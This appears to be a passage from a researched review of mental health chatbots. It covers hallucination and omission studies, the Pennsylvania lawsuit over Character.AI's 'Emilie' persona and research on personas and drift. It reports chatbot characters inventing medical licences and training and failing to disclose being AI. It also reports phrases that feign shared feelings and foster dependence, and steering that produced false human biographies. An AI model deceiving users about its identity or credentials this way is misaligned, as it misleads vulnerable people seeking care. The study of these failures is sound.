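Ni and colleagues built each question from four elements. The user's background consisted of up to three details, such as an age, a level of education or a role as carer. The topic came from a list of ten. The context, meaning the situation behind the question, came from posts on the peer support forums hosted by Reddit and HealingWell or from the researchers' own scenarios. The tone was described by up to two of twelve labels, such as hopeless, angry or grateful. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, turned each combination into a first-person question of at most 300 words. It also filtered out implausible combinations, such as a retired teenager, before experts reviewed the rest. Three annotators labelled each answer independently, and senior medical informatics experts settled their disagreements.

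| Topic | Questions | Answers with a hallucination | Answers with an omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 174 | 10.9% | 13.2% |
| Finding professional care | 155 | 9.7% | 10.3% |
| Anxiety | 300 | 8.3% | 14.0% |
| Depression | 348 | 7.5% | 18.7% |
| Social life and relationships | 179 | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| Treatment approaches | 272 | 6.6% | 9.2% |
| Crisis and suicidality | 163 | 4.3% | 36.2% |
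| Specific comorbidities | 189 | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Identity and self-perception | 184 | 2.2% | 8.7% |
| Administrative and legal concerns | 98 | 0.0% | 6.1% |

Answers to questions about medication and finding care contained the most hallucinations. Both kinds of question require specific facts, such as a drug's interactions or the name of a service, which is consistent with the argument that models invent what they could not learn as a pattern. Legal questions are an exception, because they also require specific facts but none of the 98 answers to them contained a hallucination.

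The 4.3% hallucination rate for crisis questions is based on seven answers with hallucinations. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 9%, so the true rate may be no lower than average. The 36.2% omission rate is more certain because it is based on 59 answers with omissions, and it is nearly twice the rate for any other topic.

### What the matched comparisons found

Raw rates cannot separate the effects of the four elements, because a question about suicide is also likely to have a desperate tone. Ni and colleagues therefore ran four rounds of matching, one for each element. In each round, they used the other three elements to estimate every question's probability of leading to a failure. They paired each question that had led to a failure with one that had nearly the same estimated probability but had not, dropped questions without a close match, and checked whether the two groups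 differed in the remaining element.

Only context made a significant difference; user background, topic and tone did not. In 76 matched pairs, questions that led to hallucinations averaged 21.9 words and a US school grade reading level of 12.7, against 17.1 words and grade 10.1 for their matches. In 135 matched pairs, questions that led to omissions averaged 21.6 words and grade 12.4, against 12.9 words and grade 9.7. The questions that led to omissions also had more ambiguous pronouns, subordinate clauses, medical terms and expressions of uncertainty.

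Ni and colleagues conclude that tests built from short, tidy questions underestimate the risk of omission. Their data offer some support for this, but the difference in length is only five to nine words, so we can infer little from it about a client who writes four paragraphs about her week.

The null results are also weaker evidence than they appear. For example, only 1.6% of the questions, or about 33, mentioned a non-binary user. At the average rate, about two of those answers would contain a hallucination, which is too few to reveal a difference between groups. For topic, the matching may have removed part of the effect it was meant to measure, because an urgent tone and a frightening situation are much of what makes a question a crisis question. The lack of a significant difference is therefore not a reason to dismiss the 36.2% omission rate.

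The paper's abstract nevertheless lists both tone and context as risk factors. The evidence for tone comes from two other analyses. In one, the researchers trained a classifier to predict failures and calculated how much each feature contributed to its predictions. The labels "hopeless", "anxious" and "confused" were among the strongest contributors to predicted omissions. Ni and colleagues caution that such contributions do not establish statistical significance.

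In the other analysis, GPT-4o compared failing questions with nearly identical ones that had received acceptable answers, and rated from 0 to 3 how much each of six problems distinguished them. Emotional load averaged 2.46 for omissions and 2.00 for hallucinations. Ambiguity scored higher for both, at 2.67 and 2.77. Only 66 of the 273 omissions had a close enough match to be included. Tone is therefore a plausible risk factor for omissions, but the matched comparison did not confirm it. One of the failing questions was "How long does depression last?", which suggests that questions can cause failures by lacking detail as well as by being long.

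The study has other limits. It tested only one model, using single questions instead of conversations. Another language model wrote the questions, and only 29.1% of them used a context from a naturalistic source. The researchers also chose the mix of topics, so a service whose users asked mostly about medication could see a higher hallucination rate from the same model. The paper gives no figure for how often the annotators agreed on what counted as a hallucination.

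### Models released since

Llama 3.3 is now two years old, and newer models very probably invent less. On a set of difficult health conversations, OpenAI found inaccuracies in 15.8% of GPT-4o's responses, 12.9% of o3's and 1.6% of GPT-5-thinking's. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) records nine hallucinations by o3 in October 2025 and none by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the share of health responses its monitors flagged for a possible factual problem fell by 71% in two months. OpenAI did not give the starting share, so the remaining rate is unknown.

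None of these figures is specific to mental health. In *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis*, a study of questions about a hip disease, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced no hallucinations in 36 answers in either language, while GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate. The differences between models were not significant. Because the sample is small, a count of zero is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%, which is higher than the rate for Llama 3.3.

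Tests of 2026 models on mental health conversations mostly do not measure how often the models invent content. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) scored 20 models on 610 conversations against physician-written checklists. The best model scored about 0.62 out of 1, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot scored slightly below their predecessors. Responses gain points for including what the physicians wanted, so a score of 0.62 may reflect omissions more than falsehoods, and it does not mean that 38% of responses contained falsehoods.

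OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports results from long simulated conversations with deliberately difficult users. GPT-5.5 complied with OpenAI's mental health policy in 82.0% of replies, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 99.1%. On self-harm, compliance fell from 86.8% to 85.6%. A reply can comply with such a policy and still contain an invented statistic. OpenAI warns that the error rates in these tests do not represent ordinary use. When it replayed a sample of real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol, it estimated that 0.02% of turns would break the mental health policy.

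Omissions may be proving harder to eliminate than inventions. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), the company Mpathic tested chatbots in role plays designed by clinicians and found that they generally handled explicit suicide risk better than unclear cases. They did less well on eating disorders, missing subtle but critical signs. *K-Bench* (2026) found that leading models assessed several kinds of risk consistently, while weaker ones persistently failed to explore it. The 6.5% is therefore probably too high for today's best models, but these tests do not provide a replacement figure.

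### Why published rates differ

Published hallucination rates in medicine range from zero to more than 80%. Heydari and Alavi found no shared definition of hallucination in the studies they reviewed, and did not combine the rates because the studies differed so much in design, model, setting and outcome. Each of these differences can change the rate substantially.

Definitions of hallucination vary in breadth. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* treats medical hallucination as an umbrella term with seven categories, including unsafe recommendations and failure to follow instructions. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026) uses a much narrower definition, in which a wrong answer that expresses uncertainty counts as an error but not a hallucination. A model could therefore lower its hallucination rate on that test by expressing uncertainty when it gives wrong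 answers.

The rate depends just as much on what is counted. In *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models*, a model turned transcripts into nursing records. On average, 2.35% of a record's content was hallucinated, but 8.56% of records contained at least one hallucination. Longer answers widen this gap. If each claim had an independent 1% chance of being false, an answer with ten claims would have nearly a 10% chance of containing a false one. Ni and colleagues' 6.5% is a share of Llama's whole answers, not of its individual statements.

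Hallucination rates also depend on the questions researchers choose. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), the same three small models hallucinated on 72.3% of answers to HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and on 30.3% of answers to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Some researchers set out to provoke errors. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes a February 2025 audit of five chatbots, and BMJ Future Health (2026) explains that the auditors wrote their questions to push the models towards misinformation. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* cites one study that found no fabricated responses to 60 questions from carers, and another in which models elaborated on invented clinical details in their prompts in up to 82% of cases. The second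 result shows how easily a false premise can mislead a model, but most users do not deliberately include one.

Chatbots hallucinate at different rates even when asked the same questions. *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems* compared answers about heart failure with a clinical guideline and found hallucinations in 5.6% of DeepSeek's answers and 14.8% of Perplexity's. The two reviewers agreed closely, which is easier when a guideline gives the answer to most questions.

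Counselling rarely has such a guideline, so the measured hallucination rate depends more on who the annotators are. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) used annotators with computing degrees. Hussain and colleagues sought unanimity among clinicians, patients and other groups. The hallucination rate was 1.97% in their main data set and 24% in a second set of mental health conversations they used.

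A hallucination rate also counts every hallucination equally. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) argue that a made-up citation and a made-up treatment protocol would affect a clinician's actions very differently. An invented statistic about grief and an invented dose differ at least as much in their effect on a counselling client.

### Facts about the person that the model cannot check

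An annotator who sees only a question and an answer can also miss advice that is wrong for the particular user. For example, a user might ask whether a common sleeping tablet is safe and get advice that is right for most adults. If the user takes another drug that makes the tablet dangerous but doesn't mention it, the annotator can't tell that the advice is wrong for them.

Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025) generalise this difficulty in *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry*. They argue that a language model tends to give the reply that would suit a typical person who wrote the same message. Psychiatric patients are more likely than others to mean something different by a message, or to take the reply in an unusual way, so a reply that suits most people may harm them.

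The main example is the message "The cartel is after me. What should I do?" If a cartel really is pursuing the writer, advice to contact the police or go into hiding is sensible. If the writer has poorly treated paranoid schizophrenia, the same advice treats a delusion as fact and may strengthen it. The wording is identical in both cases, so it gives the model no basis for choosing the right reply.

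Even knowing the truth would not determine the right response. A psychiatrist who recognises a delusion may acknowledge the patient's fear without endorsing the belief, gently test the belief against reality, or change the subject. The choice depends on the patient's state, the trust between them and the stage of treatment. Garcia and colleagues add that questions and requests are neither true nor false, so they cannot count as hallucinations, but they can still do harm.

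Arguably, the model does not need to know everything about the person. It can ask, give an answer that is safe whatever the missing facts are, or refer the person to someone who can find out.

In OpenAI's comparison, physicians judged that GPT-5.5 Instant failed to seek needed context less often than older models, and less often than physicians who wrote their own replies. Garcia and colleagues accept that asking questions helps, but argue that someone in an acute crisis may be unable to describe their state or may not realise which details matter, that being questioned can add to their distress, and that a text chatbot cannot see a tense face. Some patients also lack insight into their illness, and a man with a delusion about a cartel will sincerely confirm that it is after him. He would tell a psychiatrist the same, but the psychiatrist can watch him, read his records and perhaps speak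 to his family.

Careful wording is a stronger answer to the argument. The chatbot could say that this sounds frightening, tell him to call emergency services if someone is threatening him now, and ask what has happened today. That reply is reasonable whether or not the cartel exists, so a good response sometimes doesn't depend on whether the user's claim is true.

In a March 2026 *JAMA Psychiatry* study, Elaine Shen and colleagues tested three versions of ChatGPT with 79 statements that a person with psychosis might plausibly make and 79 ordinary ones for comparison (The Washington Times, 2026). All three versions had high rates of inappropriate or only partly appropriate responses to the psychotic statements, according to JAMA Network. GPT-5 did better than the free version, although the confidence intervals overlapped. *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations*, in Psychiatric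 News, reports that the researchers considered the rates unacceptable for clinical use. These results confirm the danger that concerns Garcia and colleagues, but only partly support their explanation. The statements were meant to express psychotic experiences, so the models not only lacked facts outside the text but also mishandled signs within it, and better training could correct much of that mishandling.

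Referral to a professional is already routine in language models' replies. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, gave 41 models 19 case descriptions, each in three versions: a clinician describing a patient, a carer describing a relative, and a person describing themselves. Advice to see a professional appeared in 95% of replies to carers and patients, and in 66% of replies to clinicians. Of 541 replies that mentioned a benzodiazepine for generalised anxiety, 539 included a warning about dependence, a time limit or a statement that the drug was not a first choice. Such warnings protect people whose histories the model has not been given.

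This caution can make advice safer for a person about whom the model has little information, but it can also make the advice less informative. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that the US regulator has approved for binge-eating disorder. Flathers and colleagues found that when the question was simply what the model would recommend, the drug came up in 92% of replies to clinicians but only 18% of replies to patients. When patients asked specifically about medication, the figure rose to 79%. A patient who did not know to ask would usually not have learned that the drug existed. Flathers and colleagues do not call this an omission, because they chose not to define correct answers when experts so often disagree about suitable treatment.

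The atypicality argument therefore shows that a model cannot guarantee a suitable reply to every person, but not how often replies are unsuitable. It is strongest when the person's account is misleading and the right reply depends on the truth. Garcia and colleagues do not rule out chatbots in psychiatry. They would start with closely supervised support for mild depression or anxiety, and would require new evidence before extending the same chatbot to people with psychosis.

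## Invented credentials, experience and feelings

A person in therapy relies on facts about the therapist, such as whether the therapist has a licence, as well as facts about the treatment. Chatbots invent facts about themselves too, most readily when a developer or user has given them a professional role.

### Why a role invites fabrication

Suppose a system prompt describes a character as a psychiatrist, and a user asks where she trained. In the text that models learn from, psychiatrists who answer this question nearly always name a medical school. The answer "I am a computer program and never trained" does not fit the role, so the system prompt makes it less probable. Once the model has named a school, the name becomes part of the conversation history, and later answers tend to be consistent with it.

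A model can learn the usual format of a licence number but not the digits, as with the grief clinic's phone number. The clinic does have a real number, but a fictional psychiatrist has no licence, so neither more training data nor a search of the state's register could supply the right digits. To answer truthfully, the model has to step out of its role and say that there is no licence.

Kindroid, which runs a site of customisable chatbot characters, gave a similar explanation to the news organisation Spotlight PA. It said that a model playing a physician produces a plausible licence number just as it would invent a legal citation or a patient's history (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*). White had tested doctor characters on Kindroid, Talkie, Janitor, Replika and Nomi, and characters on all five sites gave a false Pennsylvania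 medical licence number. Talkie's "Dr. Jenna", for example, gave "12345". ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed under the same circumstances.

The Replika test shows the effect of the role most directly. When White asked the character whether it was a doctor, it said it could not give advice and recommended seeing a healthcare provider. After White told it that it was a doctor, it gave a licence number when asked. Lu and colleagues also obtained invented human histories by shifting a model's internal activity, so the role does not have to come from an instruction.

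### The Pennsylvania case

On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, which runs the role-play service Character.AI, over one such character. The allegations are in the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026).

According to the petition, a state investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account and searched for "psychiatry", which brought up many characters. He chose "Emilie", whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April. The investigator wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, tired all the time and unmotivated. The character mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess if medication might help, it replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a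 Doctor."

The character also told him that it had studied medicine at Imperial College London, had practised for seven years and was registered as a psychiatrist with the UK's General Medical Council. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it replied that it was licensed there too and had done "a stint in Philadelphia". It then gave the licence number PS306189, which the state says is not valid. One would expect the Philadelphia detail from the mechanism above, because the model had already produced a London doctor, and time in Philadelphia would help explain why she held a Pennsylvania licence.

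The state relied on its existing Medical Practice Act rather than a specific ban on AI therapy, which some other states have passed. The Act forbids anyone to practise medicine, or attempt to offer to practise it, without a valid licence. The state does not have to prove that Emilie's advice harmed a user for a court to order the practice to stop. Governor Shapiro's administration announced that it was also seeking a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continues.

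Character.AI declined to comment on the litigation. In a statement included in Michigan Public's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI over claims chatbot posed as doctor* (2026), it said that its characters are fictional, created by users, and intended for entertainment and role-play. It also said that every chat has a prominent disclaimer telling users to treat everything a character says as fiction, and that the company warns users not to rely on characters for professional advice. The law firm Dechert also describes Emilie as user-created.

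No ruling appears to have followed by early December 2026, and Character.AI is now in bankruptcy. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) announced the filing on 12 October and cited "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Two days later, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy court, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the attorneys general want any buyer to remove characters that present themselves as therapists, doctors or attorneys.

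Character.ai named the winning bidders on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC bid over $32 million for the consumer platform and intends to keep it running. Disney bid $20 million for other assets, including a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete them around the end of the month. In the announcement, the company promises that the buyer will maintain high safety standards, but does not mention characters that pose as clinicians.

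### Role-play or false statement

Character.AI's defence treats the licence number as part of a story. The character's creator asked for a psychiatrist, the user chose to talk to one, and the disclaimer told him that it was fiction. On this view, the character no more lied than an actor who plays a surgeon lies about having a medical degree. The opposing view is that the character made a false statement of fact to someone who had described symptoms of depression and asked whether it was qualified to help. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) called such conduct "obvious deception". It had led a coalition that complained to regulators about therapy characters the previous June.

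An evaluator who accepts the first view should treat the licence number as successful acting because it fits the character description. An error would be an inconsistency, such as naming a different medical school ten minutes later. An evaluator who accepts the second view should check the number against the state's register and count it as a fabrication, however well it fits the character. A test that scores only consistency can therefore give a chatbot a higher score for impersonating a doctor more convincingly. In Huang and colleagues' scheme, the reply is both faithful to its instructions and factually fabricated, so an evaluation needs to report faithfulness and factual accuracy separately.

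One possible compromise is to let the user's question determine whether a model playing a role must say that it is an AI. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) proposes rules of this kind. The model need not disclose this when asked "Are you the captain of the starship?" or "Do you feel lonely sometimes?", because the user may be continuing the story. It must step out of the role when the user checks what is real, as in "Wait, just checking — you're still an AI, right?" These rules work well for fiction, but they appear to treat "Are you licensed in Pennsylvania?" as a question about the role, like the one about the captain, even though a cautious patient would ask exactly that. Rules for counselling would need to treat questions about qualifications as checks on reality.

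The role-play view is most persuasive when the same person writes the character and talks to it, as White did on some sites. It is weaker for Emilie, because the investigator found the character through a search and did not write it. Nobody knows how many of the 45,500 interactions came from people who wanted help rather than people playing a game, and it may not be possible to tell from the chat text alone.

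The disclaimer is also weak because the character can contradict it. *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a Character.AI persona called THERAPIST that claimed to be a licensed counsellor trained in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). A small line at the bottom of the page told users to treat everything the persona said as fiction. The persona had taken part in more than 40.1 million conversations. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician whom White interviewed, doubted that such disclaimers get through to users.

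*AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) cites an experiment by Metzger and colleagues in which an authoritative conversational style increased people's trust, and warning them beforehand about possible inaccuracies did not reduce it. This is limited evidence, but it suggests that a disclaimer is a poor reason to leave invented credentials out of a hallucination count.

### Whether models in expert roles disclose that they are AI

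Diep's own experiment measured how a professional role changes what models' answers reveal about them. Diep tested 16 models with published weights, ranging from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, with each of six system prompts in separate conversations. Four prompts described a human professional (a neurosurgeon, a financial adviser, a small business owner or a classical musician). The two controls were an empty prompt and one describing an AI assistant. Each conversation had four questions in a fixed order, about how the model had acquired its knowledge, how it reasoned, what its limits were and how it could justify trusting its own methods. With 50 conversations for each combination of model and prompt, this produced 19,200 responses.

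Another language model judged whether each response acknowledged being an AI, directly or indirectly. Describing the model's training or denying human experience counted as disclosure. The disclosure rate was 99.8% and 99.9% under the two control prompts, but averaged 36.2% under the professional prompts, ranging from 60.1% for the financial adviser to 24.0% for the neurosurgeon. On the first question, which asked how it had acquired its knowledge, the neurosurgeon persona disclosed only 3.8% of the time. Some models instead described medical school, surgical residencies and clinical experience, which Diep calls "credential fabrication".

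The models could identify themselves as AI, since they did so almost every time when they had no professional role. A larger model was not a safe choice, because models of similar size differed widely and the specific model explained more of the variation than its size did.

In a second experiment, Diep kept the neurosurgeon role and changed the instructions. The original prompt led to disclosure in 22.7% of responses. Adding "Always prioritize honesty" raised this only to 26.2%, but adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6%. A general instruction to be honest may have little effect because a model can follow it while staying in the role, as an honest neurosurgeon would. The specific instruction is easy for a developer to add, but about a third of responses to prompts that included it still contained no disclosure.

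These rates do not transfer directly to counselling, because none of the roles was a therapist. Diep also tried only one wording for each role. The neurosurgeon's prompt mentioned renown, 25 years of experience and top medical centres, while the financial adviser's mentioned helping hundreds of clients, so the gap between their rates may reflect the biography as much as the profession. A response that failed to disclose being an AI was not necessarily false, since a model could discuss the limits of surgery without mentioning a residency or its training data. A response that acknowledged being an AI counted as disclosure even if it went on speaking as a surgeon.

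*RealityTest* (2026) tests models in roles such as a bank's customer service agent or an AI companion by asking them questions about their identity that human participants wrote or spoke. The system prompts give no instructions about disclosure. A grader sorts the replies into explicit disclosures, ambiguous replies and explicit claims to be human, such as "No, I'm Marcus". Only the first group counts as disclosure, but separating the other two is useful for counselling because a client has less reason to ask again after a false answer than after an evasive one.

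### Deceptive empathy

A chatbot can present itself as someone with a life and feelings even if it never mentions a degree. Iftikhar and colleagues identified this problem by asking practitioners what went wrong when language models acted as counsellors. From May 2023 to October 2024, they observed seven peer counsellors trained in CBT as they wrote system prompts for models including GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The counsellors tested the prompts on themselves in 110 sessions and discussed the results in 60 focus groups.

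Three licensed clinical psychologists then reviewed 27 simulated sessions. The researchers created these by having a model write the counsellor's next reply in public transcripts of human peer counselling, so no real clients were exposed to a possibly harmful chatbot. The researchers sorted the practitioners' observations into 41 codes, reduced these to 15 risks, and matched each risk to professional standards such as the American Psychological Association's ethics code.

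| Theme | Risks |
|---|---|
| Lack of contextual adaptation | Rigid use of one method; dismissing the client's lived experience |
| Poor therapeutic collaboration | Overlong replies that crowd out the client; imposing solutions; validating unhealthy beliefs; "gaslighting", such as wrongly suggesting that clients cause their own difficulties |
| Deceptive empathy | Relational phrases that imply a self; a pseudo-therapeutic alliance built on self-disclosure |
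| Unfair discrimination | Gender bias; cultural bias; religious bias |
| Lack of safety and crisis management | Greater danger to users who cannot recognise bad advice; poor handling of crises; failure to recognise limits and refer; abandoning the client |

Only some of these are hallucinations; abandonment is closer to an omission. In one simulated session, the model told a lonely and distressed client that it could not help and suggested talking to a professional or a trusted person. A psychologist objected that it had not offered a crisis line.

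"Deceptive empathy" covers phrases such as "I hear you", "I understand" and, in one session with a client whose mother had died, "Oh, dear friend. I see you." Practitioners thought these phrases create a false sense of connection and could eventually lead to dependence. One psychologist compared them with the familiar technique of telling a patient who mentions a sleepless night, "I've had some sleepless nights myself." This is usually true when a therapist says it, but from a chatbot it is an invented experience, like Emilie's stint in Philadelphia.

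The method is good at finding problems that a fact-checker would miss, because the people who judged the replies knew what a counsellor should do at that moment. It does not establish how often each problem occurs, and the models are now at least two years old. In the simulated sessions, the client's next message came from the original transcript, so there was no way to see whether a phrase such as "dear friend" misled or comforted the client.

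### Affective hallucination

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Being Kind Isn't Always Being Safe*, turned a similar concern into a measurement. They define affective hallucination as a model's simulation of emotional presence that misleads users into perceiving a genuine relationship. It has three dimensions:

- **Emotional enmeshment** suggests a shared feeling, as in "I know exactly how you feel."
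- **Illusion of presence** suggests real companionship, as in "I'm here for you always."
- **Fostering overdependence** makes the model a main source of support, as in "Please keep reaching out whenever you need someone. I'll be waiting."

Their test, AHaBench, consists of 500 messages to a chatbot, adapted from posts in five Reddit communities on ADHD, PTSD, OCD, Asperger's and depression. The researchers made some of the messages sound more dependent, for example by adding "You are the only one I am leaning on". With a psychiatrist's guidance, they also wrote a reference reply to each message that acknowledged the person's distress without promising a bond. GPT-4o scored models' replies from 0 to 6, and a score of 2 or below counted as an affective hallucination.

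Before any special training, the rate was 8% for Qwen2.5-7B, 41% for Llama 3.1-8B and 74% for Mistral-7B. The larger 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 had a rate of 24%, so size did not help here either.

Kim and colleagues then trained the three smaller models on replies to 5,000 further messages, using direct preference optimisation. This method takes a message x with a preferred reply y⁺ and a worse reply y⁻, and minimises the average of

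−log σ(β[log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))])

Here π is the model during training, π₀ is the original model, σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls when the preferred reply gains more probability, relative to the original model, than the worse reply does. After training, the rates were 2% for Qwen, 0% for Llama and 4% for Mistral, and scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning changed little.

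The result depends on a judgement about how distant a chatbot should be. GPT-4o chose the preferred replies by rating their neutrality, harmlessness and helpfulness, and Kim and colleagues gave neutrality one and a half times the weight of each of the others. With equal weights, the trained Llama model still had an affective hallucination rate of 17%. GPT-4o also graded the final test, so the models could have learned to write replies that it rates highly. Kim and colleagues checked this by grading with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as well, and the improvement was nearly the same. Two psychiatrists who had not helped to build the test agreed with GPT-4o on whether a reply was an affective hallucination in 86% of cases before the models were trained and 96% after.

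This agreement shows that different judges can apply the scoring guide consistently, but not that the replies mislead anyone. The definition refers to what users come to believe, while the test covers only the wording of single replies. The study also didn't measure whether users found the more neutral replies helpful, which matters because a model can avoid affective hallucinations by being cold, just as it can avoid factual errors by abstaining.

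### Whether warm language makes a claim

One could object that none of this is hallucination, because warm language does not state facts. When a bank clerk says "I'm sorry to hear that", nobody wonders whether the clerk is really sad. The phrase is a courtesy, and a counselling chatbot that avoided all such courtesies would be unpleasant to talk to. Kim and colleagues partly concede the point by acknowledging that their three dimensions have no objective ground truth.

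The two studies disagree on which phrases are acceptable. Kim and colleagues recommend "I am sorry to hear that" as a neutral formula, but one of Iftikhar and colleagues' peer counsellors gave almost the same words as an example of what feels wrong coming from an AI. A chatbot could pass one standard and fail the other with the same sentence. Iftikhar and colleagues also hold that any self-reference by a model is deceptive because the model has no self to refer to. This is a philosophical position that an annotator cannot check in a transcript.

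The objection holds for courtesies but not for every warm statement. If a chatbot tells Dana, "I'm so sorry about your brother", it makes no claim she could act on. "I lost my brother too" is false whatever one thinks about machine feelings, because the model never had a brother, and an evaluator can count it as a hallucination alongside a false licence number. "I understand what you're going through" is ambiguous, because it might mean only that the model has followed her account, or it might imply a shared experience. Whether it is acceptable is better left to clinical judgement than to a hallucination count.

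Whether the promise "I'll always be here for you" holds depends on the company that runs the service. When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, it told users in *An Update on Character.ai* that it would wind the platform down if it found no suitable buyer.

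## How a persona drifts during a conversation

Persona drift develops over several turns, so a tester who reads only the opening of a conversation may miss it. Researchers have offered two main explanations. One is that the instructions behind a persona lose influence as the conversation gets longer. The other is that certain kinds of message, especially emotional ones, move the model away from its usual character. Counselling involves both long conversations and emotional messages. Shorter sessions would help if length were the cause, but would do little if a single painful disclosure were enough to cause drift.

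### Fading attention to the system prompt

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, gave the older explanation. They had two copies of the same chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds. One copy might have to reply in French and the other to sound joyful. They then went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a fixed test question, and had a short program score the new answer from 0 to 1. For the French instruction, the score was the estimated probability that the answer was in French. They wrote 100 system prompts, some of which gave the chatbot a character, and averaged the scores over 200 conversations.

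Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, followed its own instructions less and less over eight rounds of conversation. It also began to follow its partner's instructions, which it could only have picked up from the partner's messages.

Li and colleagues linked this drift to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. When the model computes the next token, each of its many attention heads gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The system prompt's share is the sum of the weights on its own tokens:

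π(t) = α₁ + α₂ + … + αₛ

Here t is the number of tokens so far, s is the number in the system prompt, and α₁ to αₛ are their weights. If a head spread its attention evenly, a system prompt of 200 tokens would have a 20% share after 1,000 tokens and 2% after 10,000. In a head from a smaller Llama 2 model, however, the researchers found that the system prompt's share stayed nearly constant while the model wrote a reply, then fell sharply between replies.

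They explain this with a simplified mathematical model in which the chatbot's internal representations of its own words stay close to that of the system prompt, while another speaker's words can introduce something new. If this is right, a trainee's questions would weaken the effect of a simulated client's instructions more than the client's own answers would.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that these observations show only that drift and fading attention occur together. They also tried an intervention that raises the system prompt's share of attention from π to πᵏ, with k between 0 and 1, and scales down the other weights to match. With k at 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The chatbot then followed its instructions better but scored somewhat lower on a test of general knowledge. Extra attention can therefore strengthen an instruction, but this does not show that fading attention caused the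 drift, because the same boost might help an instruction that had weakened for another reason.

Later work still attributes drift mainly to attention. Leins and colleagues cite Patel and colleagues, who argue that attention cannot strengthen its focus on a task as competing material builds up. But this can explain only why a model loses a persona assigned by a system prompt. The default Assistant persona comes from post-training, so it does not depend on text at the start of the conversation. If it also drifts, there must be another cause.

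### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues studied the default persona in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. To measure how far a model had moved from that persona, they first recorded the model's internal activity as it played other characters. With Claude's help, they wrote a list of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and five system prompts for each. The model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role. Another language model judged how fully each response took on the role, and the researchers discarded responses that failed to do so.

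As a model processes text, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. For each role, Lu and colleagues averaged the activations at a middle layer over all the tokens in the responses. The result was one list of numbers, or vector, per role. They did the same for the model behaving normally. The Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages:

v = (average activations of the default Assistant) − (average of the vectors for fully played roles)

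A response's position on the axis is its projection, ⟨h, v⟩, calculated by multiplying each activation in h by the corresponding number in v and adding the results. A high value means the model's internal state resembles its usual Assistant state.

The researchers also calculated the direction along which the role vectors differed most, without using the default Assistant. In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants, and the default Assistant lay close to the consultants' end. At the middle layer, the direction's similarity to the Assistant Axis was above 0.71, where 1 means the same direction. Characters in these models therefore seem to differ mainly in how closely they resemble the Assistant.

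The axis is only one possible measure. The main directions of difference between roles accounted for 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats, and much of the rest probably reflects subject matter and wording. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar direction but treats it only as a measuring scale, without assuming it is the single correct one.

Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis influences behaviour by adding or subtracting a multiple of v while the model was writing, a technique called steering. They chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and researcher. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it ordinarily replied that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Steered the same way while playing a nutritionist, it claimed to be "Dr. Elara Quinn",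 with more than a decade of experience and several professional certifications. The system prompt was the same with and without steering, so the change in activations produced the false biographies.

Qwen was the most likely of the three models to invent a human life for itself, Gemma tended to adopt non-human identities, and Llama adopted human and non-human identities equally often. Stronger steering made the models' language mystical and theatrical.

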